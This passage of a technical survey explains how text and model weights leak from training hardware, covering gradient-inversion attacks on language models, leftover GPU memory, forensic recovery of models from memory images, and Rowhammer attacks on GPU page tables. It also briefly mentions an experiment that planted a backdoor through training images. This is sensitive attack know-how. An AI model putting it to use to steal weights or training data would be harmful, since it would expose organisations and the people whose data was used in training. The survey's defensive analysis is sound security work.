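Noise is a greater problem for the span test, because a token from the batch may no longer lie exactly inside the span. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for vectors that come as close as possible to the spans of up to 15 layers, and takes the nearest vocabulary token only at the end. The paper tests the attack on Google's Gemma 3 4B with Wikipedia passages.

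*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) combines gradient matching with a penalty for vectors outside the span. It then orders the words by checking which partial sentence produces a gradient most similar to the real one. The method also works on BERT and other models in which DAGER's search becomes impractical. When tested on BERT with a batch of four clinical notes, it recovered a newborn boy's name nearly correctly and the fact that he had been admitted to intensive care, but garbled the word "sepsis".

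The studies report ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of individual words or tokens regardless of order; 100 is perfect. These are results for passive attacks without added noise:

| Source | Model | Batch | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 32 film reviews | 98.0 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 64 film reviews | 2.8 |
| *DAGER* | Llama 2 7B | 128 film reviews | 99.7 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92.2 |
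| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16 clinical notes | 77.0 |
| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2 | 128 clinical notes | 20.2 |
| Meerza and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 short sentences | 52.3 |
| Meerza and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 64 short sentences | 69.1 |

The newer methods are not always better. When Meerza and colleagues ran both attacks on GPT-2 with 32 short sentences, DAGER scored 91.2 and their own method, FedSpy-LLM, scored 63.6. FedSpy-LLM does better when the span test fails, as it did on the batch of 128 clinical notes, where DAGER recovered nothing.

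### LoRA and altered models

Organizations often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Only B and A are trained, so the gradients are much smaller. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) says that the rank r, the number of columns in B, is typically between 1 and 64, and points out that DAGER works on LoRA only if the batch has at most r tokens. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 with LoRA, but at a rank of 256.

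FedSpy-LLM does not have this strict limit, but it also loses accuracy. On Llama 2 7B with four short sentences, it scored 96.6 with full fine-tuning, 55.7 with a federated version of LoRA, and 41.1 with adapters, which also train a few added weights.

MineGrad avoids the limit by assuming an active attacker, a server that alters the model's weights before sending the model out. The server gives each position in the text a distinctive vector with very large values and sets the frozen layers to pass token embeddings through almost unchanged. It also chooses the values of A so that each column of B's gradient is almost entirely one token's embedding, multiplied by a known factor. The server then divides by the factor, subtracts the position vector and looks up the token. Each layer reveals up to r tokens, so four layers at rank 4 are enough for a 16-token text.

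Sami and colleagues recovered such texts from five datasets using RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT. They recovered 98% to nearly 100% of the tokens with eight texts in a batch, and 42% to 52% with 64. The altered model is useless for its actual task, so a client who watched the loss might notice. However, the attack needs only one round of training, so the server would already have the text by then.

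These figures do not apply to an attacker who only intercepts gradients. In a company's own cluster, an attacker would have to alter the starting model, for instance by replacing a checkpoint, and find a way to read the gradients. The operators of an expensive run are also more likely to watch its loss.

### Gradients inside one cluster

A company that trains on its own cluster does not send gradients to outsiders, but they are still in its GPUs' memory and cross the network between its machines. An intruder who can read GPU memory would usually do better to look for token IDs or token embeddings, which are easier to convert to text. Gradients matter more if the intruder gains access after the program has discarded the activations, or can only see network traffic.

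In data-parallel training, where each machine works on its own texts, many systems average the gradients with a ring all-reduce. The machines cut their gradients into pieces and pass these around a ring, each adding its own numbers to a piece before sending it on. If a machine receives 0.5 for some weight and sends on 0.7, its own gradient for that weight is 0.2. Someone who can read a machine's incoming and outgoing traffic can therefore reconstruct its full gradient, apart from rounding errors, unless the cluster encrypts the traffic.

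Zhu and colleagues warned in 2019 that any participant in such a ring could steal its neighbors' training data. With two machines this is plausible, because each can subtract its own gradient from the total. In a longer ring, a machine receives one piece that contains only its neighbor's numbers, and the other pieces are already sums over several machines. The unmixed piece could still be useful to an attacker, because DAGER needs the gradients of only two matrices. Zhu and colleagues' experiments reconstructed data from gradients but did not intercept traffic in a cluster.

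The attacker's position also determines how much text is mixed into a gradient. Feng and colleagues note that averaging the gradients of m clients with b texts each is equivalent to using one batch of m × b texts. The final average on a large cluster is therefore much harder to invert than one machine's gradient. In the setup of Sun and colleagues, each GPU keeps an eighth of the training state, so an intruder who reads a GPU after the GPUs exchange gradients would find only a slice of that average.

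### How much large batches protect

The span test works only if the gradient combines fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. One sequence of 2,048 tokens is below this limit, but two sequences reach it, and the full batch of 8,192 tokens is twice the limit. Large pretraining runs commonly combine millions of tokens in one update, so this method can't recover their text exactly from the averaged gradients.

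Some information can survive beyond the limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) treats a mixed gradient as a combination of a few candidate texts and uses differences between the model's attention heads to separate them. It reports recovering meaningful text from batches as large as 128 texts, which is very small for pretraining but matches some fine-tuning runs. The zero rows in the embedding table's gradient also reveal which tokens were absent, and this leak has no sharp limit. A batch of millions of tokens includes nearly every common word, so the nonzero rows for those words reveal little, but a nonzero row for a rare name or chemical term would still show that it occurred.

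Gradient accumulation also produces large batches, but it protects less against someone reading GPU memory. The program splits the batch into micro-batches, processes them one after another and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. After the first micro-batch, the memory contains the gradient of that micro-batch alone. For later micro-batches, an intruder who copies the running total before and after one of them can subtract to get its gradient. An observer on the network sees only the total if the machines wait until the end to exchange gradients.

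Combining several weight updates before sharing them does not necessarily hide the text. *DAGER* reports a score of 95.4 for its attack on a client that made ten training passes over 16 film reviews, four reviews at a time, and sent only the overall change in the weights.

### Clipping, noise and rounding

Most large training runs clip gradients to prevent unusually large updates. The usual method multiplies the whole gradient by one factor if its total size exceeds a limit. This scaling does not change which rows are zero or which vectors lie in the span, so it should not stop either attack. In ordinary data-parallel training, the program clips after the machines have exchanged their gradients, so the gradients sent over the network are unclipped.

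Meerza and colleagues nevertheless found that clipping somewhat weakened their method, which compares whole gradients as well as spans. On BERT with four film reviews, the score fell from 77.2 without a defense to 62.9 with clipping and 59.1 with clipping and weak noise. They did not test stronger settings because the model's accuracy had already dropped substantially.

Kalikman and colleagues tested more noise on Gemma 3 4B. They added random numbers with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient before the attacker saw it:

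| Noise σ | 1 passage of 16 tokens | 8 passages of 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero at every noise level above 0. In a separate fine-tuning test, Gemma's accuracy hardly fell until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise in the attack experiments. There may be a range in which noise defeats TIGER without harming the model. The right amount depends on the size of the gradients, so a level that works for Gemma may ruin another model's accuracy or fail to protect its training text. Differential privacy, which a later section covers, scales the noise to a limit on each example's influence.

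The program also has to add the noise before machines exchange gradients, or an observer on the network will still see clean gradients. Even with noise added before the exchange, the clean gradients have already been in GPU memory.

Storing gradients in 16 bits introduces rounding errors. Kalikman and colleagues found that this reduced TIGER's score only from 99.1 to 94.5 on four passages, while DAGER's score fell to zero. However, *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision. The two studies used different models and different thresholds for the span test, which may explain the disagreement. TIGER's score of 94.5 is enough reason not to rely on 16-bit rounding as a defense.

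## Rebuilding data and models from raw memory: LeftoverLocals and AI Psychiatry

The attacks on vectors and gradients start from clean arrays of numbers. Someone who copies raw memory gets a run of bytes in which a weight, a token ID and part of an old picture can look alike, so they have to work out where each array begins, what shape it has and which layer it belongs to. How hard this is depends mostly on their access. A co-tenant may recover a few megabytes of leftover memory at a time, while a machine administrator can copy everything, including the program's records of where its arrays are.

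### Pictures from leftover GPU memory

An operating system fills host memory with zeros before giving it to another program, but for years GPU memory was not cleared this way. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, exploited this with an unprivileged program. It filled the free GPU memory with a fixed value and waited for the amount of free memory to jump, which meant that another program had probably just released some. Any bytes that now differed from the fixed value were likely to be data left by the other program.

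The residue did not include the width of a picture, so the attackers had to infer it. Neighboring rows are usually similar, so the pixel values roughly repeat once per row. A Fourier transform detects this repetition and gives the length of the row. The program recovered all 29 photographs in one test, and parts of a Gmail inbox that the Chrome browser had left behind. In another test, the attacker and victim used separate virtual machines that took turns on one GPU, and the program recovered 25 of the 29 photographs completely and two partly.

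These experiments used AMD and Nvidia cards of the time. Manufacturers have since patched many such flaws, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). The method also depends on a regularity that weights and hidden states lack, so someone attacking a neural network needs other clues.

### A leak in local memory

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a leak in a different part of the GPU, its local memory. Each of the chip's many compute units has its own local memory, a small, fast scratch area that Nvidia calls shared memory. The weights and activations are stored in global memory, which holds gigabytes and is available to the whole chip. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, for example, has 20 GB of global memory and 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB of local memory in total.

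A program uses the GPU by launching kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. These are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A GPU kernel copies the numbers it needs more than once into local memory, computes with them, writes the result to global memory and ends. The copies stay in local memory after the kernel ends, and on the affected GPUs nothing cleared them before the next kernel started, even when that kernel belonged to another user.

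In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested for the leak with two programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with the number 123. The other read local memory without first writing to it, and on affected GPUs it found the 123s. This worked between different users of a machine and between Docker containers, which operators often use to isolate programs. The reading program needed only permission to run GPU code, which ordinary programs usually have. A victim would be unlikely to notice, because GPU systems do not log reads of uninitialized memory.

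### Reconstructing a chatbot's answer

Sorensen and Khlaaf then used the leak to eavesdrop on a chatbot. The victim ran WizardLM 7B, an openly published language model, on the Radeon card with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running such models. The attacker's program ran on the same GPU and repeatedly copied local memory.

The attacker first had to identify the model. Each copy contained up to 5.5 MB, roughly half weights and half inputs to a layer. Over the model's 33 layers, this came to about 181 MB per query, including about 80 MB of weights. That is only a small part of the model, but Sorensen and Khlaaf assume it is enough to recognize a published model, which the attacker can then download in full.

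The second step targeted the output layer, where the model multiplies its last hidden state by the output matrix to score every possible next token. The matrix, at about 128 MB, could not fit into local memory, but the hidden state took up only 4 KB, and the kernel kept all of it there to multiply it by every row of the matrix. The attacker captured the hidden state, multiplied it by the downloaded output matrix and obtained the next token. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, so repeating this revealed the answer as it appeared. SipIt has to search for the text that led to a hidden state, but this attack needed only a single multiplication because the attacker wanted the token that came next.

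The attacker found the output layer's input by looking for a 4 KB block with zeros on either side, which was the right block nearly every time. The recovered text was missing a token if the attacker's kernel did not run immediately after the output layer, and repeated a token if the kernel ran twice in a row. Incomplete vectors produced related words, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned other technology companies. Sorensen and Khlaaf give no accuracy figure, but the answer in their published example is easy to follow.

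LeftoverLocals made one change to the victim's software. It replaced the original llama.cpp routine for this multiplication, which kept partial sums in local memory, with one that kept the whole vector there, as optimized GPU code usually does. According to the paper, the attack would also have worked against the original routine, but with a more complex calculation.

Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the attack on inference, and it would not carry over directly to training. In Sun and colleagues' setup, the output layer processes a batch of 8,192 hidden states, or 67 MB. Local memory would hold only small tiles of these vectors at a time, so a listener would collect fragments of hidden states, weights and gradients from whichever kernel had just finished. A fragment of a token embedding might still identify its token, since few rows of the embedding table would match it on even a few dozen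 numbers. Fragments of later hidden states would be much harder to use, because the attacker would not know which position or part of the vector they came from.

### Affected GPUs and fixes

The table combines Sorensen and Khlaaf's tests with the manufacturers' responses, most of which appear in Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024).

| Manufacturer | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two graphics cards and a GPU built into a processor | No fix at disclosure; later an optional protected mode |
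| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and a MacBook Air M2 | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips and some older devices; the M2 still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two Android phones | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in this test, but Google found one on other devices | Driver update in December 2023 |
| Nvidia, Arm, Intel | No confirmed leak | Nvidia and Arm said their devices were unaffected |

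Most large training runs use Nvidia GPUs, so LeftoverLocals probably did not affect them. AMD also makes GPUs for training, but the AMD devices tested were consumer products. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that the researchers thought data centers might be affected too.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's later fix, an operating mode that prevents programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. Registers are the small storage areas that a GPU's processors compute with directly. The mode is off by default, according to AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which covers a related leak. An administrator has to turn it on and accept some loss of speed. On Linux, a small GPU program called a "cleaner shader" does the clearing, and it wipes local memory as well as registers. Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner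 Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* reported a patch that adds it for one family of AMD GPUs.

When a system wipes local memory, it has to keep other users' kernels off the GPU until the wipe has finished. One Linux driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory in 2024, but it did so with a separate kernel after the computation. Sorensen and Khlaaf pointed out that an attacker's kernel could run between the two and read everything left in local memory.

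Similar flaws have continued to appear. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes one in which the company's Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, so another program on the same GPU could read what was left. Linux 6.10 includes the fix. This flaw could be more serious for training than LeftoverLocals, because global memory contains whole arrays of weights, activations and gradients. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) listed another flaw, in which GPU firmware did not properly clean up shared registers.

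A company can avoid most of this risk by not sharing GPUs with strangers. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought it unlikely that large cloud providers shared GPUs in a vulnerable way, though they could not confirm it. Large training runs usually use dedicated GPUs, so the greater concern for them is that the next customer might read data left in global memory after the run ends.

### Finding a model in a memory image

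*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that finds a neural network in a memory image (the forensic term for a full copy of a machine's memory) and gets the network running again.

AI Psychiatry is designed for cases such as a crash involving a self-driving car whose model has continued to learn on the road. Investigators would need the exact model that was in the car at the time, because its weights would no longer match the manufacturer's copy. An intruder with administrator access could use the same method to steal a model.

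AiP needs images of both host memory and GPU memory. Oygenblik and colleagues copied host memory with LiME, which runs inside the Linux kernel, so installing it requires administrator rights. For GPU memory, they used a feature of Nvidia's debugger that stops the program and saves what it has on the GPU.

The GPU image is of little use by itself. It contains the weights as long runs of numbers, with no names or shapes and nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. That information is in host memory, where Python and the training framework keep track of every array. AiP therefore starts there:

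1. It finds the Python program in the operating system's list of running programs. Within that program, it finds the garbage collector, the part of Python that tracks objects so that it can free unused ones.
2. It goes through the objects that the garbage collector tracks and looks for one with the structure of a neural network, such as an object named ResNet that contains layers.
3. It follows the addresses stored in that object from layer to layer until it reaches the tensors, which are the arrays of numbers. The record for each tensor gives its shape, its number format and the address of its data.
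4. If the address is on the GPU, AiP goes to that place in the GPU image and reads as many numbers as the shape requires.
5. It creates an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered numbers.

The first layer of one traffic-sign model, for example, had the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. AiP found three tensor records in host memory that might belong to it. Two did not point to valid GPU memory and belonged to tensors the program had already freed, so AiP discarded them and read 864 numbers at the address in the third. In a training run of Llama 3 8B, the record for the embedding table would give a shape of 128,256 × 4,096 and a 16-bit format. The table would occupy the 1.05 GB starting at the recorded address.

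### Results on finished models and during training

Oygenblik and colleagues tested five types of model, each on three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch. The models classified traffic signs, small photographs or film reviews.

| Framework | Versions | Models recovered | Weights per model | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 15 of 15 | 2.8 to 94.6 million | 17 minutes to 5.9 hours |
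| PyTorch | 1.6, 1.10, 1.11 | 15 of 15 | 0.9 to 60.3 million | 1 to 11 minutes |

AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30 models, and each rebuilt model scored the same on test data as the original.

The largest of these models had about one eighty-fifth as many weights as Llama 3 8B. Size had little effect on the time, however. In TensorFlow 2.3, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than one with 94.6 million. Most of the work was sorting through objects in host memory, which was faster for PyTorch because PyTorch links a model more directly to its tensors. In some TensorFlow images, AiP had to reject hundreds of invalid tensors.

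In another experiment, Oygenblik and colleagues trained two image models continuously and made a memory image every five minutes, ten for each model. Every recovered model was as accurate as the live model had been when the memory image was made. Partway through, they added training images that taught the models a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes a wrong answer. The models recovered from later memory images contained the backdoor. A memory image can therefore give an intruder newer weights than the latest checkpoint.

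It can also contain training data. AiP can output the tensor that holds the model's current input, such as the pixels of an image. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that investigators could use this tensor to learn the input format. In a language model, it contains the token IDs.

PyTorch keeps the same kind of record for gradients and for Adam's moments, so an extended version of AiP could probably find them too. Oygenblik and colleagues did not test this, and all their models fitted on one GPU. If a training run splits its state across eight GPUs, an intruder would need memory images from all eight, preferably from the same training step, and would have to reassemble the state from them.

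### Zen: recovering the code as well

Weights alone are not always enough to run a stolen model. If a company has written its own type of layer, AiP recovers that layer's weights but not the instructions for using them. *Achieving Zen*, presented by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues in February 2026, describes a tool that recovers both.

Python translates a program into bytecode, a compact set of instructions, and keeps it in host memory while the program runs. Zen collects this bytecode and picks out the functions that belong to the model's layers. In one drone system, it found 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the model. Zen then compares the model with a library of published models to find the one it was based on. Finally, it changes the published model's code wherever the recovered code differs.

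The tests covered seven published models and 14 customized ones, each with up to 8 billion weights. Zen matched every customized model to the right original and got all 21 running again, including Llama 3 8B. Without the recovered code, only one of the 14 customized models could run in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models.

The image models performed exactly as before, and the small language models' loss differed by at most 0.02. The check on the Llama models was less strict because Oygenblik and colleagues had no access to the original test data. Instead, they read the models' output for 100 text samples and judged whether it was reasonable. They made all the memory images for Zen during inference.

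### Why encrypting the file is not enough

A company might encrypt its checkpoints so that a stolen file is useless. But the GPU normally cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the program must decrypt them when it loads the file, which leaves an unencrypted copy in memory. Oygenblik and colleagues point out that Zen bypasses file encryption for this reason.

File encryption still protects against someone who steals a disk or opens a storage folder without the key, but not against an administrator who copies memory while the model is loaded. The decryption key usually passes through host memory too, and an intruder who finds it there could also open older checkpoints. File encryption also does not stop GPUBreach, an attack that reads live GPU memory by forcing bit errors.

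AiP and Zen both need a complete, readable memory image. Hardware that encrypts memory while the program runs can prevent an administrator from making one.

### What remains after PyTorch frees memory

PyTorch frees a tensor once no part of the program refers to it. Freeing updates PyTorch's own records but doesn't erase the tensor's bytes, which stay in GPU memory until something overwrites them. PyTorch usually keeps the freed block for its next tensor, because requesting new memory from the GPU driver is slow. The candidates AiP rejected included freed tensors that had not yet been overwritten.

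During training, most data left in GPU memory is probably overwritten quickly, because each step creates arrays of about the same sizes as the one before and PyTorch tends to reuse the same blocks. After the last step, nothing overwrites the data from the final batch. If a researcher leaves a notebook session open overnight after fine-tuning, token IDs and hidden states may still be in GPU memory the next morning.

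Sometimes PyTorch has not freed the memory at all. *RKSC* (2026) describes how, in inference software for models with 9 billion weights, deleting the model could leave a matrix of about 1.8 GB on the GPU because another part of the program still referred to the matrix. *From Code Smells to Best Practices* (2025) warns of the same problem in PyTorch programs that store tensors for later use. PyTorch will not reuse memory that the program still refers to, so the data can stay there for as long as the program runs.

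Several common ways of freeing memory do not erase it:

| Action | Effect on the old contents |
|---|---|
| Deleting a variable | None until PyTorch reuses the memory |
| Emptying PyTorch's cache | PyTorch returns unused blocks to the driver without overwriting them |
| Ending the program | The driver takes back all the memory; whether it clears it depends on the driver and its settings |
| Writing zeros to a tensor before deleting it | Erases that tensor but not copies elsewhere |
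| Restarting the machine | Resets the GPU and its memory, as Zhou and colleagues note |

A program that clears memory by writing zeros must also overwrite temporary copies made by the libraries it uses, and clearing local memory means changing every kernel that uses it. Sorensen and Khlaaf also warn that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may remove the clearing step because the program never reads the zeros.

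Clearing global memory used to be slow. *EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019) reports that an old Nvidia card took about 20 seconds to clear global memory, compared with 0.22 milliseconds for local memory. The paper proposes erasing only the parts with the most varied content. In a test on document images, erasing a fifth of the memory pages was enough to reduce the attacker's text-recovery score from 80 to less than 10 out of 100, because much of a document is blank. Weights and hidden states have few blank areas, so this shortcut would save little in training. It is also less necessary now, because a GPU that can write 2 TB per second needs only about 0.04 seconds to overwrite 80 GB.

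### Copies in crash dumps and swap files

When a program fails, as large training runs often do, the operating system may save a copy of the program's memory to disk, called a crash dump, to help engineers find the cause. A dump of host memory could contain batches of text waiting to be processed, access keys and, if the program was saving a checkpoint in the background, a copy of the weights and optimizer state.

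An ordinary crash dump leaves out GPU memory, but Nvidia's tools can save it separately. The AI Psychiatry experiments used GPU dumps of this kind. Someone who found a host dump and a GPU dump from the same moment might be able to rebuild the model without ever accessing the running machine. AI Psychiatry would need some adaptation, because Oygenblik and colleagues used images of the machine's entire host memory rather than dumps of one program.

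Engineers also tend to share dumps, for example by copying them to a shared folder or attaching them to a bug report for a supplier. People who could never have read the machine's memory can then open the files.

Swapping copies memory to disk even when nothing fails, as it did in Andersen and colleagues' fine-tuning test. The swapped pages can stay on the disk after the program ends and even after the machine loses power, and deleting the dataset and checkpoints does not remove them. The operating system cannot swap out page-locked memory, where batches wait for the GPU, but it can swap out the text and token IDs in the data loader's ordinary memory.

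Administrators can turn off swap and crash dumps on training machines, though losing the dumps makes failures harder to diagnose. They can also encrypt swap with a random key that exists only in memory. The key disappears when the machine shuts down, so the old pages on the disk become unreadable. Encrypted crash dumps need a key that outlasts the crash, because engineers have to read them afterwards.

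## Breaking the separation between GPU users: GPUBreach

Clearing memory after use protects only data that a program has finished with. A training run must keep its weights and current batch in GPU memory while it runs, and other programs on the same GPU must not be able to access them. The GPU enforces this with page tables, which record the memory each program may use. In 2026, researchers showed that an ordinary program could corrupt these tables on some Nvidia cards. One of the attacks, GPUBreach, gave the program access to all of the GPU's memory.

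### How page tables separate programs

Each program refers to GPU memory by its own set of virtual addresses. The GPU translates these into physical addresses using the program's page table, which records where each block, or page, of memory is located. The driver, the system software that controls the GPU, writes the page tables. Nvidia's driver mostly uses 2 MB pages, so the embedding table of Llama 3 8B fills about 500 of them.

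Suppose two programs have these page tables:

| Program | Virtual page | Physical page |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0 | 12 |
| Training run | 1 | 13 |
| Attacker | 0 | 28 |
| Attacker | 1 | 29 |

When the attacker's program reads its page 0, it gets physical page 28. None of its virtual addresses lead to physical page 12, so it cannot request the training run's data. But in binary, 28 is 11100 and 12 is 01100. If the first bit of the attacker's entry changed from 1 to 0, the attacker's page 0 would lead to physical page 12, which holds the training run's page 0.

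Programs do not have permission to change page tables, but Nvidia GPUs store the tables in the same memory chips as users' data, so a physical fault in those chips can change the tables.

### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The memory normally prevents errors by restoring, or refreshing, all charges many times a second. But if a program accesses the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a cell in an adjacent row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014. The attacking program needs access only to its own rows, not to the row where the bit flips.

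In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer errors on a discrete graphics card. They caused eight bit flips across four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out.

Even one bit flip can ruin a model if it hits the right part of a weight. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Lin and colleagues tested five image-recognition models, and a single flip reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%.

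These models were already trained. Training usually rewrites the 16-bit weights from the master weights at every update, so a bit flip in the 16-bit copy would last one step at most. It could still produce a bad gradient, which would enter Adam's moments. A flip in the master weights would last longer, and the next checkpoint would include it.

### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

Flipping a bit in a page table changes what the attacker's program can read, whereas flipping a bit in a weight damages one model and gives the attacker no information. The same University of Toronto group attacked page tables a year later in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). They caused 34 flips in six banks of an A6000. Nine of those flips could shift a page-table entry by a useful distance, from 16 MB to 32 GB.

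A shifted entry exposes only one other page, which may be empty. GPUBreach therefore arranges for the entry to point to a page holding another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data and enter any physical address. This lets it read and change all of the GPU's memory without causing further errors. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, and the attack itself took less than 20 seconds. The program needed only permission to run code on the GPU.

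Lin and colleagues used this access in three ways on the GPU:

- They stole secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library. Each key was in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and they captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The GPU software overwrote freed memory with zeros, but the attacker had read the key before that.
- They extracted weights from a long-running language-model server. Weights are an easier target than keys because they stay in memory for as long as the server runs.
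- They changed one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations. Five image models fell from accuracies of 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the cause, because the weights were intact.

None of the victim programs was training a model, but the access does not depend on what the victim is computing, so on a vulnerable card it should also expose token IDs, hidden states, gradients and optimizer state. Copying 2 MB took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds. At that rate, an attacker who knew where the token embeddings were stored could copy all 67 MB of them from Sun and colleagues' batch in about 10 milliseconds or less, well within one training step.

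Copying all 48 GB took more than 10 seconds, during which a training run might update its weights several times. The copy would then mix weights from different steps. It would probably still work as a model, since one update changes each weight only slightly, but it might not be exact enough for SipIt to recover text from hidden states.

### Getting from the GPU to the host

A GPU's page tables also control which parts of host memory it can read and write. An attacker who can rewrite these tables may be able to take over the whole computer. Three groups published attacks of this kind in 2026: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge.

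GDDRHammer and GeForge differ mainly in which level of the GPU's page tables they corrupt, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GDDRHammer corrupts an entry in the lowest-level table, while GeForge, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, corrupts the directory above it, which points to the lowest-level tables. Both give the attacker control of GPU memory and, from there, of host memory. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware.

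GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach host memory only if the machine's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can access. It is often off by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access some host memory, because the driver and the GPU exchange messages there. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where Nvidia's driver used values from these messages without checking them. By altering a message, they made the driver overwrite the operating system's memory and gained root access (full administrator rights).

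An attacker who already controls one GPU still gains from root access. If a training run is spread over eight GPUs in one machine, an attacker with root can target all eight, the batches waiting in host memory, and any checkpoint the machine can open. They could also capture the two memory images that AI Psychiatry requires.

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

The earlier attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to detect and repair errors. On the A6000, it can correct one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two, but not correct them. Those attacks produced so few flips that two rarely fell in the same group, so turning on ECC stopped them.

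In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a more intense form of Rowhammer. With ECC off, it reduced the time for a complete takeover of an A6000 from 21.9 hours with the GPUHammer method to 1.1 minutes. Nearly all of the 21.9 hours was spent looking for a suitable bit flip. The table uses the paper's comparison of the five attacks, and the flip counts are for an A6000 with ECC off.

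| Attack | Flips per bank | What it attacks | Full control of the host? | Shown with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Weights | Not shown | No |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Page directory | Yes, with IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Page table | Yes, even with IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Page table | Yes, with IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Page table | Yes, even with IOMMU on | Yes |

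With ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 and recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. They also found one group with three flipped bits. Three flips can produce the same pattern in the check bits as a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, counts this as a successful correction, and the program continues with wrong data.

This silent error was enough to gain root access, even with the IOMMU on. The attacker could also use detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped it. Of the 94 errors, 26 changed a suitable part of a page-table entry. With the IOMMU off, the attacker could use these to gain root access before the driver stopped the GPU.

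The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported root access on all four cards in the study with ECC on. The experiments support this only for the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not allow ECC to be turned on. The A5000 may well be easier to attack, since it had 306 double flips and two triple flips in four banks with ECC off. But the attack that defeated both ECC and the IOMMU was shown with only one triple flip on one A6000.

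An attacker can also stop the victim's work. On the A6000, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error ended every program on the GPU and forced a reset. A training run would lose its progress since the last checkpoint, and if it used several GPUs, one GPU's failure would usually stop them all.

### Cards that resisted, and the HBM question

Large training runs mostly use data-center GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, which have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than GDDR6. None of these studies produced a bit flip on an HBM card.

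| Memory | Cards with bit flips | Cards without |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, newer "Ada" workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | None | A30, A100 |

The GDDR6 row shows that memory type alone does not determine whether a card has bit flips. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 belong to the same Ampere generation as the A6000 but had no flips. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two cards' memory chips may have different built-in protection against Rowhammer, which other access patterns might still get past. They searched 1 GB of memory on each of the resistant cards they tested. The A100 result comes from the GPUHammer project, which used the older and much weaker method. According to the project's website, so few cards have been examined because GPU memory is soldered on, so testing another sample means buying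 or renting another GPU.

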